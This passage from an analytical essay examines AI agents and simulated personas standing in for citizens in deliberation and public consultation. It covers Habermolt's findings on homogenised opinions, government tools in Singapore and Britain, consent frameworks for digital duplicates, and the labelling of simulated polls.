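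*One Person, One Bot* (2025) defends this kind of arrangement by comparing it to hiring a lawyer. It describes AI surrogates as dedicated delegates that a person employs, not political clones, and adds that they can process more technical material than the person could. The comparison answers the objection about permission well, since people often authorise others to speak for them. But a lawyer normally asks her client before accepting a settlement, and can lose her licence for ignoring instructions. A Habermolt agent chooses which deliberations to join, and its user may not know about them until later.

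### What happened on Habermolt

By the time of the May 2026 report, the website had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see how well the agents expressed different people's views, Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, on a scale where 1 means that two texts match. Opinions that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, scoring 0.649, compared with 0.745 for those that agents wrote from their notes. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

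Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the sameness doesn't seem to come from one model. Longer notes didn't help either. Low and colleagues suspect that the base model's default position on a topic replaces the agent's information about its user. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is still consistent with the reduced variety of opinion that other researchers found in simulated groups.

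Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the website, only eight had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the other 83 were satisfied or had never looked. If a user fixes a mistake in her agent's notes, only its future opinions change. She has to find and edit the old ones herself, which takes more work the more active her agent is.

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations, and concluded that statements people recognise as their own tend to be vague. Two language models judged whether each agent's profile and opinion fitted a statement better than they fitted a plain summary, and scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it:

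| Method | Better fit than the summary, GPT / Claude (per cent) | Ease of acting on it, GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking | 62 / 93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model call, with an instruction to be specific | 26 / 87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The GPT judge's assessment supports their conclusion, but by the Claude judge's assessment the specific statement fitted almost as well and was much easier to act on. Neither assessment involved asking the users. The judges compared each statement with the agents' notes and opinions, so the fit could be high even if these misrepresent the people the agents stand for.

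Gudiño-Rosero avoids representing individuals, partly because of concerns about privacy, manipulation and citizens losing their political skills. The alternative is to model political parties from records of their decisions and statements, as a tool for making their reasoning easier to trace. A party's spokespeople can publicly reject what an agent says for it, a safeguard that most simulated citizens lack.

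### What governments use

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of a government replacing a public consultation with simulated citizens. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate how communities will react, but it names no specific governments.

Singapore comes closest to replacing real participants with simulated ones. *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by the government's technology agency, GovTech Singapore, describes Echo, a tool the agency uses to test draft announcements on AI personas that draw on transcripts of real focus groups. In a trial with a sample announcement about subsidies for low-paid workers' wage increases, a persona representing small-business owners objected to the cost and the paperwork, while one representing critical intellectuals asked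 what would change once the subsidies ended. Clearer wording might answer the small-business persona's objection, but the other persona's question is about the policy itself.

GovTech treats these reactions as hypotheses to take to a focus group, not as public opinion, and wants "sharper focus groups, not fewer conversations". That rule is sensible but hard to keep under pressure, because Echo takes minutes and a round of focus groups can take months. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, expect organisations with such tools to be tempted to do fewer interviews. They add that people judge a policy partly by whether they feel consulted.

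Governments that use AI in citizen participation mostly use it to process what real people say. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) lists simulation as one of nine uses across 22 countries, but the most widespread are analysing comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. In Britain, a tool called Consult sorts responses to government consultations by theme. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the government's claim that Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions on water reform in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

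Other projects help people deliberate remotely. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden, where more than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them in social care. The organisers then randomly chose 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online discussions. In California, more than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires used a state website to weigh 19 recovery policies and agree on an action plan, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), whose writers call the pilot a success.

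These projects weaken the argument from cost. If software lets officials read 50,000 real submissions in a few days, they have less reason to invent respondents. But Chris Schmitz, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, warns that people can also use AI to flood consultations with objections.

A consultancy, The PSC, advertises a method that would turn real people's submissions to a consultation into synthetic "representatives" of groups such as industry and civil society, so that no lobby or loud respondent dominates. Balancing the groups may be a good idea, but how much weight each deserves is a political choice, and officials should make it openly rather than leave it to a supplier's software.

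### Consent and disclosure

An agent modelled on a real person also raises the question of whether that person agreed to it. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for AI models that emulate particular people, living or dead. The framework has two tiers, based on harm and proportionality, and four supporting values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value counts depends on the setting, so a duplicate acceptable in a classroom may not be acceptable in medicine.

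Two other philosophers, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had already proposed a principle that sets a minimum standard for creating and using digital duplicates. Danaher summarises it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), and concludes that the risks are significant and hard to reduce. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* lists two of the principle's requirements: creators must anticipate and prevent foreseeable harm, and duplicates should appear only in suitable settings, without substituting for a person's presence. An agent taking a citizen's place at a public consultation would seem to break the second requirement.

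The law may not protect people from being simulated without their consent. In Sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who also contributed to Hurshman and colleagues' paper, says that creators should always obtain consent, but that nothing legally stopped them from proceeding without it at the time.

Proportionality helps separate two cases from earlier experiments. The Shin-Kori twins were each built from only five demographic facts, so people could not recognise themselves in one, and running it in a study could do them little harm. A twin built from a two-hour life interview could answer questions the interviewee was never asked, in something like her own words. Her consent to the interview doesn't cover this use. She should know which subjects the twin may discuss, who can run it, whether anyone will publish its answers, and how to have it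 deleted.

Privacy and control can conflict. To prevent surveillance, Novelli and colleagues recommend "noisy" personas that share traits with a population but don't copy anyone. Nobody can correct such a persona, because it doesn't represent a particular person. A Habermolt user has to be able to identify her agent to correct it. Anonymous personas therefore suit tests of a briefing or a recruitment plan, while an agent that speaks for someone in a decision needs a real person who knows about it and can overrule it.

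Readers also need to know when results are simulated. In March 2026, the news website Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. According to New Statesman (2026), the figure came from a simulation by a start-up called Aaru, and the article at first didn't say so. A reader could reasonably have taken it for a poll. Calling such a result an "AI-assisted survey" would be almost as misleading. An honest label for the Korean personas would say that researchers simulated 640 citizens with a language model and asked no members of the public. When an agent speaks for a real person, the label should also say whether that person has read and approved the text.
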